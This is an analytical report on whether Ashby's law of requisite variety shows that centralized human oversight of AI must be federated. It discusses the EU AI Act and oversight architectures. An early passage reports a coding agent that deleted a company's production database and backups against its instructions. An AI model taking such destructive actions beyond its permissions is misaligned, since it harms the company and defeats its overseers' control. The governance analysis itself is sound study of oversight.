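# Requisite Variety and the Limits of Centralized Human Oversight of AI

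## Human oversight, central bodies and the spread of AI uses

Human oversight of AI means people watching AI systems in use and stepping in when something goes wrong or is about to. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The specific task matters because a hospital triage tool, a bank's credit model and a company's coding agents fail in different ways and at different speeds, and different people can recognise their failures.

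Triage tools help emergency department nurses decide which patients to treat first. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* evaluates a tool in American hospitals that uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate the risk that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. Within seconds, the tool converts these estimates into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5, which the nurse is free to change. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* explains that a level that is too low delays the treatment of serious illness, while one that is too high uses up scarce resources and worsens crowding for other patients. Nurses have three to five minutes for the whole judgment, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The nurse in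 front of the patient is therefore best placed to catch an error. The models are also specific to each site, so experience with the tool at one hospital only partly applies at another.

A credit model that scores loan applicants can reject someone who would have repaid, approve someone who will not, or refuse members of one group more often than it should. These errors are rarely visible in a single case, because defaults take months or years to occur and unfair patterns appear only across many decisions. For the latter reason, Gaube and colleagues assign checks on group fairness to reviewers who work with aggregate data. The clerk who handles an application can correct a wrong address or a misread payslip, but only an analyst with records of all the lender's loans can see that the model itself is at fault.

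Coding agents write and change software with little supervision, and many can run commands on a company's live systems. On 24 April 2026, one of them deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion, made with a single call to the company's cloud provider, took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents. Other failures are slower and harder to see. Fortune (2026) describes an AI assistant whose code looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's own system, and would have taken down its database on release. A good programmer from another firm could easily have approved that code, because only insiders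 knew the system it had to fit.

A deployment is one AI system that one organization puts to one use in its own setting. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseers of a deployment are usually either experts in its field or "oversight experts" trained in how AI systems fail. Oversight expertise transfers more easily between fields. Someone who knows how models drift, or how people come to trust them too much, can be useful in both a hospital and a bank, whereas knowledge of emergency medicine is of no use in lending.

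### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", which writers on AI often treat as synonyms. It uses "control" for operational measures that people put in place before a system runs or exercise while it is running. A hard limit on what an agent can delete is a control, and so is a rule that a person must approve each deletion. Oversight consists of policy and governance, or of work done after the event, such as reviewing logs, investigating accidents, hearing appeals or imposing liability. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects and repairs them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it has to work through some control, since an alarm about an agent's behaviour can't prevent harm unless someone has the means to stop the agent.

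The boundary between oversight and control is less firm than these definitions suggest. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a human inspector works at the end of an automated production line. They leave it to management whether to describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside or as a control within a larger system that includes both. They also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and intervenes, which is very close to control. Most other authors, including Gaube and colleagues, use "human oversight" for both. An oversight body, meaning the people and institution responsible for supervising AI uses, will usually do some of each. The distinction is still worth keeping because control requires someone to intervene at the right moment, while oversight can often happen later but requires a wider view.

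Both depend on somebody noticing that a failure has occurred, which Manheim and Homewood call the *sine qua non* of oversight. They argue that human reviewers miss some failures through ordinary fallibility, and a further review can catch those. Reviewers miss others because they lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure, and then more review of the same sort does not help. Manheim and Homewood therefore doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an AI model's changes to complex software in real time, since even the software's developers often cannot tell what a change will do. The faulty code in Fortune's account did come to light before release, so slower checking by people who know the system can still succeed.

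Timing also determines how a person can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two human roles. A gate is a person whose input the process needs to reach a decision, such as a nurse who must enter the triage level. A switch is a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise continue unaided, such as an engineer who watches an agent and can halt it. A switch can intervene during the operation, at periodic reviews that change the system's future behavior, or in advance by setting limits on what the system may do. Nine seconds is too short for a person to intervene during the operation, so for an agent with access to a live database, human judgment has to go mainly into the permissions it receives beforehand.

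A human signature also does not settle who made a decision. If a lender nearly always follows a credit score, the decision may in effect be made when the score is produced. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

### Article 14 as an example of what law asks

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider is an organization that builds or commissions an AI system and releases it or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system under its own authority. For example, the maker of a triage tool is a provider, the hospital that uses it is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

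*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to implement. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer because a machine gave it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions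 for policing and border control.

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's half of the duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the responsible public authority. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

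Much of this is control in Manheim and Homewood's terms, especially the stop button. The text gives more detail on what an overseer must be able to do than on who should employ the overseer or how many deployments one person may cover. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for oversight.

The duty also does not cover every deployment. *Annex III* of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage but not coding agents. American bank supervisors have drawn a similar line. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, announces new guidance on managing the risks of banks' models and withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and too quick to change. A bank that uses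 both a credit model and coding agents therefore has official guidance for the credit model but must largely work out for itself how to manage the agents. The European duties are not yet in force. The amending regulation of July 2026 makes them apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under the product safety laws in Annex I.

### Four functions, and where each can sit

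Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight, decide what to do and intervene, and the results feed back into what they monitor next. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe nearly the same loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They treat goal-setting separately because whoever sets a goal need not be the one who pursues it. If assessing risk counts as part of deciding, oversight consists of four functions: setting standards, watching, deciding and intervening.

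A central body or a local one can perform each of them, as these invented examples show.

| Function | Central version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A ministry fixes the share of urgent cases that triage tools may miss | Each hospital fixes a limit to suit its own patients |
| Watching | One team reads the logs of all the company's coding agents | The engineers who run a database watch the agents that use it |
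| Deciding | A head-office committee rules on whether a credit model stays in use | The lending division rules on its own model |
| Intervening | A central security team revokes an agent's access | The agent's user halts the task |

Oversight can be centralized in some respects and local in others. A company may let each division set its own limits on agents while a single team monitors all of them. A regulator may write one standard for a whole country and leave the rest to hospitals. The team that monitors may have no power to intervene and may have to contact someone who does. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that reads medical scans to show how one hospital can monitor, decide and intervene both on single scans and on the tool as a whole. The radiologist spots a wrong finding, judges it a danger to the patient and corrects the report. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer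 follows error trends on a dashboard, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for other groups and reports the problem to the vendor.

The functions can be separated, but doing so creates difficulties. The people who decide need to receive what the monitors have seen in time and in a usable form, and Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring gets worse when the relevant signs are scattered across systems. They also applied their framework, on paper, to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The exercise did not measure how often this happens.

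The common forms of oversight differ in how they assign the four functions. Under centralized oversight, one body sets the standards, watches, decides and intervenes for all deployments. Under delegated oversight, a central body has others do part of this work in its name and can take the work back. Under federated oversight, several bodies decide for their own areas, within common rules and alongside a central body with limited powers. Under polycentric oversight, several independent bodies have overlapping remits and no single superior. Delegated and federated arrangements can look identical until the central body and a local body disagree. The amended AI Act provides a clear example of delegation, in which a national authority may carry out an inspection on behalf of the AI Office, the European Commission's own enforcement unit, but only at that office's request.

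The "single body" in arguments about centralization may be a national authority, such as AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, which has issued a guideline on Article 14. It may also be a company's AI committee, which approves uses in departments as different as personnel and logistics, or an AI laboratory's monitoring team, which tracks what the laboratory's own agents are doing. Their legal powers differ widely, and a laboratory's team can stop an agent far sooner than an authority can order a recall. But each relies on a limited number of people to recognise and respond to failures across deployments they do not run themselves, so the question of requisite variety arises for all three.

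In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations), set out the law of requisite variety. According to this theorem, a controller can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Does the law show that one human oversight body cannot supervise many different uses of AI, and that oversight must therefore be divided among several bodies?

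## The law of requisite variety and what it proves

The law comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a book for biologists, and the argument for it starts with survival. A mouse that meets a cat can change its posture or lose an ear and still live, but its blood volume and temperature must stay within limits. Such quantities are called essential variables. A disturbance is an event that would push one of them out of range if nothing countered it, and a controller is whatever counters it. Ashby calls the controller a "regulator", but this report avoids that word because in AI law it usually means a public authority. Outside biology, an essential variable can be anything that somebody wants to keep within limits, such as the temperature of a water bath or the share of urgent cases that a triage tool misses.

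The variety of a set is the number of distinct states in it. The base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, is often easier to work with because varieties that would be multiplied as plain numbers can then be added. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits.

A good controller keeps variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. Ashby imagines testing two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is outside.

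### The table game

To find out how much variety a controller can block, Ashby describes a game between two players, D and R. Both can see a table of letters. D chooses a row, and R sees the choice and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

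With this table R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*. But R has to change columns whenever D changes rows. If R played α every time, the outcomes would be as varied as D's moves. If R lost γ, R could at best limit the outcomes to two, because the third row would offer only *c* or *b*.

A larger table, taken from the same chapter with its columns in a different order, gives D nine moves and R only three.

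| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

No letter appears twice in the same column. Suppose R wants as few different outcomes as possible, no matter which. R can get *k* against the first three rows by playing α, β and γ in turn. That uses the only *k* in each column, so the fourth row must produce a different letter.

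The same reasoning proves the general case. R can collect a given letter at most once from each column, so with c columns one letter can cover at most c rows. To cover r rows, R needs at least r/c different letters, rounded up to a whole number. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three outcomes.

The formula also works in the other direction. If only g outcomes are acceptable, the controller needs at least r/g responses, and this minimum is the requisite variety. Against 64 disturbances with four acceptable outcomes, it is 16. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

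V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(controller)

In the example, the disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 4, so the outcomes have at least 2. If the disturbances stay the same, only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum, which Ashby summarizes as "variety can destroy variety".

### Disturbances that need no response

The proof depends on the rule that no outcome repeats within a column. Under this rule, a controller that always responded the same way would get a different result from each disturbance. Many real situations break this rule. Another of Ashby's tables has five rows and four columns, and one column reads *a, a, a, a, b*. As long as D never plays the fifth row, R can choose that column without seeing D's move and always win, so one response handles four disturbances. Another column has an *a* in the fifth row, so two responses are enough for all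 five disturbances, whereas the simple formula would require five.

Ashby extends the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear as many as k times in a column, it can cover k × c rows, and the limit becomes:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(controller) − K

K, the base-2 logarithm of k, represents variety that disappears without any choice by the controller. Ashby's examples of passive defence include a tortoise's shell, a seal's blubber and the human skull. A shell reduces a great variety of blows and bites to the same negligible knock. A fencer without armour is at the other extreme, and has to see each thrust coming and meet it with the right parry. A limit on what a coding agent may delete works like a shell, because thousands of different mistaken commands end in the same refusal.

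People often quote the law without K, as a requirement that a controller have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version as untrue in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet copes with a complex environment of foods and poisons. The tortoise is a better counterexample, because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and twenty successive choices between two actions have a joint variety of 20 bits. But the objection is correct, because the number of responses a controller needs depends both on the number of disturbances and on how many of them would have the same result if the controller never changed what it did.

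### The controller as a channel

Counting disturbances gives a daily nuisance the same weight as a once-in-a-century accident. In a second version of the law, Ashby weights events by how often they occur, using entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which event will come next. If event i has probability p(i), then H is the sum of −p(i) log₂ p(i) over all the events. Four equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them accounts for 97% of cases and the other three for 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. Entropy doesn't account for how much harm an event does, so by this measure a controller that ignored the three rare disturbances would still produce almost steady outcomes, even if one of them were a fire.

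In the entropy version, the rule about columns becomes the condition that, for a given response, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. Writing D for disturbances, R for responses, O for outcomes and a vertical bar for "given", the condition is H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R). The derivation starts from two ways of splitting the joint uncertainty of D and R:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Putting H(O|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it unchanged:

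H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R)

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty of R and O, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(O). It follows that:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

If passive defences absorb some of the disturbance, they lower this limit by K too. The last term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known. It is zero if a given disturbance always gets the same response, and the limit then has the same form as the earlier one. If the controller responds at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two cancel, and the controller removes nothing however many responses it has. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* treats the term as a measure of the controller's ignorance and credits Aulin with adding it to the law, although it already appears in Ashby's derivation. "Ignorance" is a slightly misleading name, because H(R|D) is also zero for a controller that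 always gives the same wrong response.

The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. A controller can therefore remove no more uncertainty than the information it passes on, apart from what K absorbs. Ashby concludes that a controller's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, and he identifies this with Shannon's Theorem 10. Under that theorem, a second channel that carries corrections to a noisy message can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the controller, and the message is constancy, which has zero entropy.

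The channel has two parts, one that carries information about the disturbance to the controller and one through which the controller acts on whatever it is trying to steady. Spare capacity in one part does not make up for a shortage in the other. A driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen has lost capacity in the first part, and a ship with a stuck rudder has lost it in the second.

Ashby sets an exercise about a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of 1,000,000 bits a day, which makes 10,000,000 bits for the whole army. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits a letter:

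10 signallers × 60 letters × 480 minutes × 2 bits = 576,000 bits a day

The general could not achieve complete regulation. In the answer at the back of the book, Ashby calls the channel "grossly insufficient", since at most one-seventeenth of the enemy's variety gets through. He then supposes that the general has complete intelligence but must dictate the orders, at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day. That comes to 360,000 bits a day, less than 4% of the enemy's variety. If both limits apply, dictation is the tighter one, so more signallers would not help.

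The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that every distinguishable enemy movement calls for a different response, so that K is zero, and that nobody else on the general's side responds to anything. In real battles, a division that shifts its camp by fifty metres usually poses the same threat as before, and a colonel under attack does not wait for dictated orders. The calculation is correct for a general who acts as the only controller, but it does not show how well the general's army would do.

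The same difficulty affects Ashby's remark about dictators. He writes that people commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but that as regulation it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He adds that this still has to be tested. It may be true of Hitler's own decisions, but ministries and police forces made far more on his behalf, and an analyst could reasonably count them as part of the controller. The theorem is valid wherever the analyst draws the controller's boundary, but moving the boundary changes the varieties. Ashby allows the controller to have any number of interacting parts, and in his later chapters, on very large systems, he discusses the help that a controller can get from other machines and people.

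He also separates the controller from whoever chooses its target. In the three-row table, a third player could tell R to aim for *a*, *b* or *c*. Because R can produce any of them against every move by D, this third player controls the outcome completely without knowing D's moves. Choosing among three targets takes less than 2 bits, however many disturbances R faces. This works only if R is a perfect controller, so somebody still has to supply the variety needed to counter D's moves.

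### What a controller needs besides variety

The law gives a necessary condition for control, but the nine-row table shows that the condition is not sufficient. The formula gives a minimum of three outcomes, but R cannot do better than five. R can get only *f* or *k* in the first row, *b* in the fourth, *c* or *q* in the fifth, *h* or *m* in the sixth, and *j* or *d* in the seventh. No two of these rows share an outcome, so they produce at least five. R can keep the whole table to five with *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*.

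Steady outcomes can also be bad. If R obtained *k* every time, the outcomes would have no variety, even if *k* stood for a disaster. Ashby therefore requires a thermostat to keep the temperature within close limits, and those limits must be the ones its owner wants. Sometimes the desired outcome is not available. The five-row table has no *c* in any of its four columns, so a player who needs *c* loses every time.

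A controller's variety depends on the responses it actually uses. A ship's wheel with fifty positions allows up to 5.6 bits per setting, but a helmsman who only ever uses three of them has at most 1.6 bits. In the entropy version of the law, H(R) depends on which responses the controller makes and how often it makes each one. A list of an institution's legal powers therefore gives only an upper limit on the variety of its responses, and its record may show much less. The record can also understate what the institution is able to do, since a controller that meets few disturbances has no occasion to use its full range.

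The regulator must also respond in time. In the table game, R sees D's move and replies before there is any outcome. Ashby points out that this fits a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike, but that many controllers cannot finish their response before the outcome begins to take shape. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes controllers that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. Its example is a cow in a cold wind. One mechanism in the cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. Ordinarily, however, nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body warms itself in advance, so a recorder in the brain would show the temperature rising without falling first.

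A controller that works only from errors can never keep the outcome perfectly constant, because it learns of disturbances through changes in the outcome. Accident investigations and log reviews, which Manheim and Homewood class as oversight, work this way. They can reduce later failures, but they begin only after the first failure has happened.

### The charge of tautology

The law is certain because it is arithmetic. Ashby writes that it "owes nothing to experiment" and compares it with the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The law describes how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table and makes no claim about materials or machines, so a new device could not refute it, and experiments can only supply the tables.

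Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept a "limited tautology" and denies that it is a generally applicable law. Dewhurst argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may overlook options when designing controllers. Dewhurst does accept it as one strategy that may suit some control problems.

Ashby had already granted that the law does not rest on evidence. Dewhurst's word "limited" is also fair, because the formula needs either the rule about columns or a value for K. Observations cannot contradict a theorem, but they can show that somebody has applied it where its conditions do not hold. The tortoise's survival, for example, is consistent with the law but contradicts the popular belief that a defence must always be as varied as the attack. An engineer who held that belief might spend years improving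 active defences and overlook passive ones such as a shell.

Tautologies can still be useful. The same sort of counting proves that no program can shorten every possible file without losing information, so programmers know not to try to write one. Ashby thought the law was hardly worth stating in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He expected the law to be more useful for large systems, where the answer is harder to guess. Few people would know without calculating that ten busy signallers fall short by a factor of seventeen.

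Another exercise uses the law in reverse, to infer the amount of disturbance from the amount of control. A ship's telegraph can send the engine room one of nine speeds every five seconds, or 0.63 bits a second, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, or 5.64 bits. Experience shows that together these are normally enough to keep a ship safe, so Ashby concludes that gusts, traffic and shoals do not usually produce more than 6.3 bits of disturbance a second. Strictly, the figure applies only to disturbances that the hull and keel have not already absorbed.

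The law implies that if a controller with few responses seems to handle many different disturbances, something else must explain its apparent success. The disturbances may be less varied than they look, a barrier may absorb them, or other people may be dealing with them unnoticed. The outcomes may also be less steady than they seem. Finding out which explanation is right requires observing the particular ship, hospital or bank.

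Anyone who applies the law to an organization must therefore first decide what to count as a disturbance, a response and an outcome, because the law is not a finding about organizations. One analyst could sort a bank's lending errors into ten types and another could sort the same errors into ten thousand, and they would arrive at very different varieties. Ashby was comfortable with this distance from real objects, and compared cybernetics with the physics of massless springs, which do not exist but which a physicist needs to understand a watch. The comparison is good provided someone checks how closely the real spring resembles the massless one.

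### The good regulator theorem

The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a controller has. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, asked whether a controller must also contain a model of what it controls. They argued that it must, whereas designers at the time regarded a model as an optional aid, for instance in planning how to manage the traffic around an airport. They hoped their result would also provide the basis for a theoretical neurology, since a brain that keeps its owner alive is a controller and would have to model its environment.

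The title of their paper asserts that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the theorem is narrower. It covers a system with a set of states S and a controller with a set of responses R, where the state and the response together determine the outcome. A controller is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Under the theorem, the simplest optimal controller produces its responses according to a mapping h: S → R, a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state.

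The proof begins with an optimal controller that sometimes gives one response to a certain state and sometimes another. If the two responses led to different outcomes, moving a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the two outcomes more unequal in frequency, would lower the entropy. The controller would then not have been optimal. So all the responses that an optimal controller uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them and remain optimal. This leaves a single fixed response for each state, which is the mapping.

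This is much less than most people mean by a model. The mapping in the proof can assign the same response to many different states, or even to all of them, although the paper's abstract calls the controller "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests a one-to-one correspondence. In Ashby's five-row table, if D never plays the fifth row, the simplest optimal controller plays one column every time. It satisfies the theorem even though its response never depends on what D does. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that the system could be very complex while the controller was merely an identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

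Conant and Ashby saw some of these problems. They acknowledge that other controllers can be just as successful without being models, though they consider such controllers unnecessarily complex. After reviewing many possible definitions of a model, they also remark that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title. The set-up of the proof adds two further limits. "Optimal" refers only to how predictable the outcomes are, so a controller that reliably produces the worst outcome counts as optimal. The proof also lets the response depend on the system's state in any way, which in effect assumes that the controller can always see that state. The theorem therefore does not cover controllers that see only part of the system and must infer the rest, although these have the most obvious need for a model.

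Later results reach stronger conclusions by assuming more. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle for systems described by differential equations. Roughly, a controller can keep cancelling a certain kind of disturbance when the system's details change somewhat only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and three co-authors proved a related result for agents that pursue goals in an environment whose state they can fully observe. If an agent performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse range of goals, its behaviour must contain the information needed to simulate that environment. The proof depends on the range of goals, because an agent with a single unchanging goal may need only a fixed set of responses.

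## The argument from the law to federated oversight

Applying the law to AI requires finding counterparts for its terms in AI oversight. The table gives a natural set for a body that oversees many deployments, with invented examples from hospital triage.

| Part of Ashby's model | Counterpart in AI oversight | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | An event in a deployment that would cause harm if nobody responded | After an update, the tool underrates chest pain in older women |
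| Essential variable | A harm that must stay within a limit | The share of urgent cases that the tool misses |
| Controller | The oversight body, with its staff, software and powers | A national authority for medical AI |
| Channel to the controller | Logs, incident reports, complaints and inspections | A hospital's monthly error figures |
| Channel from the controller | Orders, guidance, suspensions and recalls | An order to stop using the tool for some patients |
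| Passive defence (K) | A barrier that prevents harm without a decision by the body | Software that ranks every patient with very low blood pressure as urgent |

Ashby's game has a single disturbance, but he lets it have any number of components. A cyclist coping with traffic and gusts of wind at once faces one compound disturbance. An analyst can likewise treat the state of all the deployments under one body as a compound disturbance, which covers cases where a hospital's tool and a bank's model go wrong on the same day.

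Essential variables are harder to identify, because AI law often requires things that nobody measures. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a legal condition becomes an essential variable only if somebody can measure it, a channel carries the measurement, and a decision rule connects the measurement to an intervention. For example, the law may require that a person be able to stop an agent. An ordinary log shows what the agent did and when, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it, and a longer log of the same kind would not show this either. An overseer with only this log is like Ashby's railway signalman in fog, who knows that the fog has arrived but cannot tell where the trains are.

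### The argument in six steps

With these counterparts, the argument for federated oversight runs as follows:

1. AI deployments present very many situations that need different responses.
2. Keeping harm within limits requires a matching variety of responses.
3. The capacity of any one oversight body is smaller than this.
4. One body therefore leaves some harms unregulated.
5. Dividing oversight among several bodies adds more capacity than coordination between them uses up.
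6. Oversight should therefore be federated.

Step 2 is Ashby's law, and it is correct if "matching" allows for passive defences and a range of acceptable outcomes. Steps 1 and 3 are empirical claims about AI deployments and institutions. If both are true, step 4 follows. Step 5 is another empirical claim about institutions.

A simple case shows how large the gap in step 4 could be. One body oversees 1,000 deployments. Each day, every deployment is in one of eight equally likely conditions, independently of the others, and each condition needs a different response. Eight equally likely conditions have an entropy of 3 bits, so the disturbances amount to:

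1,000 deployments × 3 bits = 3,000 bits a day

The body can settle 50 cases a day. To settle a case, it has to pick the right response out of eight, so its capacity is:

50 cases × 3 bits = 150 bits a day

At least 2,850 bits of variation therefore remain in the outcomes, equivalent to 950 deployments that nobody has dealt with. If each deployment has only one acceptable outcome, most of these 950 will be doing harm.

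The figure of 150 bits assumes that the body takes its cases in a fixed order. A body that picked the worst 50 of the 1,000 deployments would do better, because its choice of cases would also carry information, but it would need some way to look at all 1,000. Like Ashby's example of a general who had to answer ten enemy divisions alone, this example leaves out the people who respond on the spot, here the nurses, analysts and engineers. It also assumes that every condition needs its own remedy.

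### How far writers on AI take the argument

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closest to making the whole argument. They write about companies that run large numbers of AI agents, and they hold that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". In their view, the variety of the agents' behaviour grows with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human capacity stays fixed. Their condition for adequate oversight is:

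V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the "engineered gain", the factor by which tools such as automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision multiply what people can handle. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and Telukunta and colleagues would block any deployment that breaks it. In the 1,000-deployment case, with V measured in bits per day, G must be at least 20.

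The result depends heavily on whether V is measured in states or bits. If V were a number of states, the deployments would have 8^1,000 joint states and the body 8^50, so G would have to be an 858-digit number. Bits are the sensible choice, but they weaken the claim that variety grows "combinatorially". The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of independent agents, but the number of bits grows only linearly, so twice as many agents need twice the capacity.

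Interactions between agents could make variety grow faster. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and Telukunta and colleagues warn that the risks from interaction may grow with the square of the number of agents. But a pair adds variety only if it can produce conditions that neither agent could produce alone, as when one agent writes a false entry into a shared memory and another acts on it.

Their paper also states the condition in terms of entropy, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the oversight system and A is the agents' behaviour. This inequality always holds, because the right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which is never more than H(O). Even an oversight body that did nothing would satisfy it, with zero on both sides. The argument therefore depends on the inequality with G, and Telukunta and colleagues concede that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate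 precisely in a working company.

As a remedy, they propose "federated supervision", in which each team runs the complete oversight loop for its own agents within limits set by the company. They take the idea from Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management and held that every viable unit contains the whole regulatory structure in miniature. They contrast this with a "central bottleneck", but their design still routes all the agents' access to tools and data through a centralized gateway, and the company's platform, rather than the project teams, enforces the rules. Since a company can normally take back the authority it gives its teams, the arrangement is closer to delegated than to federated oversight.

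Telukunta and colleagues support the framework with three studies of public records. Weaknesses in human supervision played a part in 69% of the 62 agent failures they classified. Governance of the interactions between agents was the weakest layer, or tied for weakest, in all 35 company deployments they scored, although they had predicted that supervision would usually be weakest. None of the three studies compares federated with central supervision, so Telukunta and colleagues base their preference for federated supervision on theory and their own experience of running such platforms.

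Janssen uses the law to make a more limited argument, that a one-time audit cannot be the only oversight of agents that choose their path as they run. The agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit. Janssen applies the law "qualitatively" and calls the result "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". This caution is justified, because an audit can lead to a hard limit on what agents can delete, and that limit keeps preventing harm after the audit ends. Janssen draws no conclusion about how many oversight bodies there should be.

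Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do, and they apply the law to effective variety. For step 3, an overloaded body may therefore have unused capacity. An authority that can suspend systems but only sends warning letters could increase its effective variety by using its existing powers, and dividing it would not make it use them.

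Other papers on AI apply the law to a single controller. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses it in the design of AI agents and points out that the information channel can be the bottleneck even when the controller's decisions are sound. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies it to language models that judge the output of other models. The feedback loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. This suggests that an overseer with an incomplete view may sometimes do almost as well as one who sees everything.

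### Total capacity and its location

Twenty bodies that each settle 50 cases a day can settle all 1,000, which gives them the full 3,000 bits. One body with twenty times the original staff, working at the same rate, can do the same. The law limits what a controller of a given capacity can achieve, however that capacity is divided. Ashby states explicitly that nothing in the model prevents the controller from "being made of parts". Steps 1 to 4 therefore show that a body with a capacity of 50 cases a day is too small for the job, but not whether to enlarge it or add others.

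Dividing the existing staff among twenty bodies would not help. Each body would settle two or three cases, and the total would still be 150 bits, or less if they spent time on coordination.

The law does count against a single point of decision. If every case has to go before one committee that can settle 50 a day, hiring more people to prepare the files does not raise that limit. More people need the authority to decide. They could be department heads acting for the central body or members of independent bodies, and their capacity would be the same either way. Delegated and federated oversight differ in who has the final say in a disagreement, which the law does not address.

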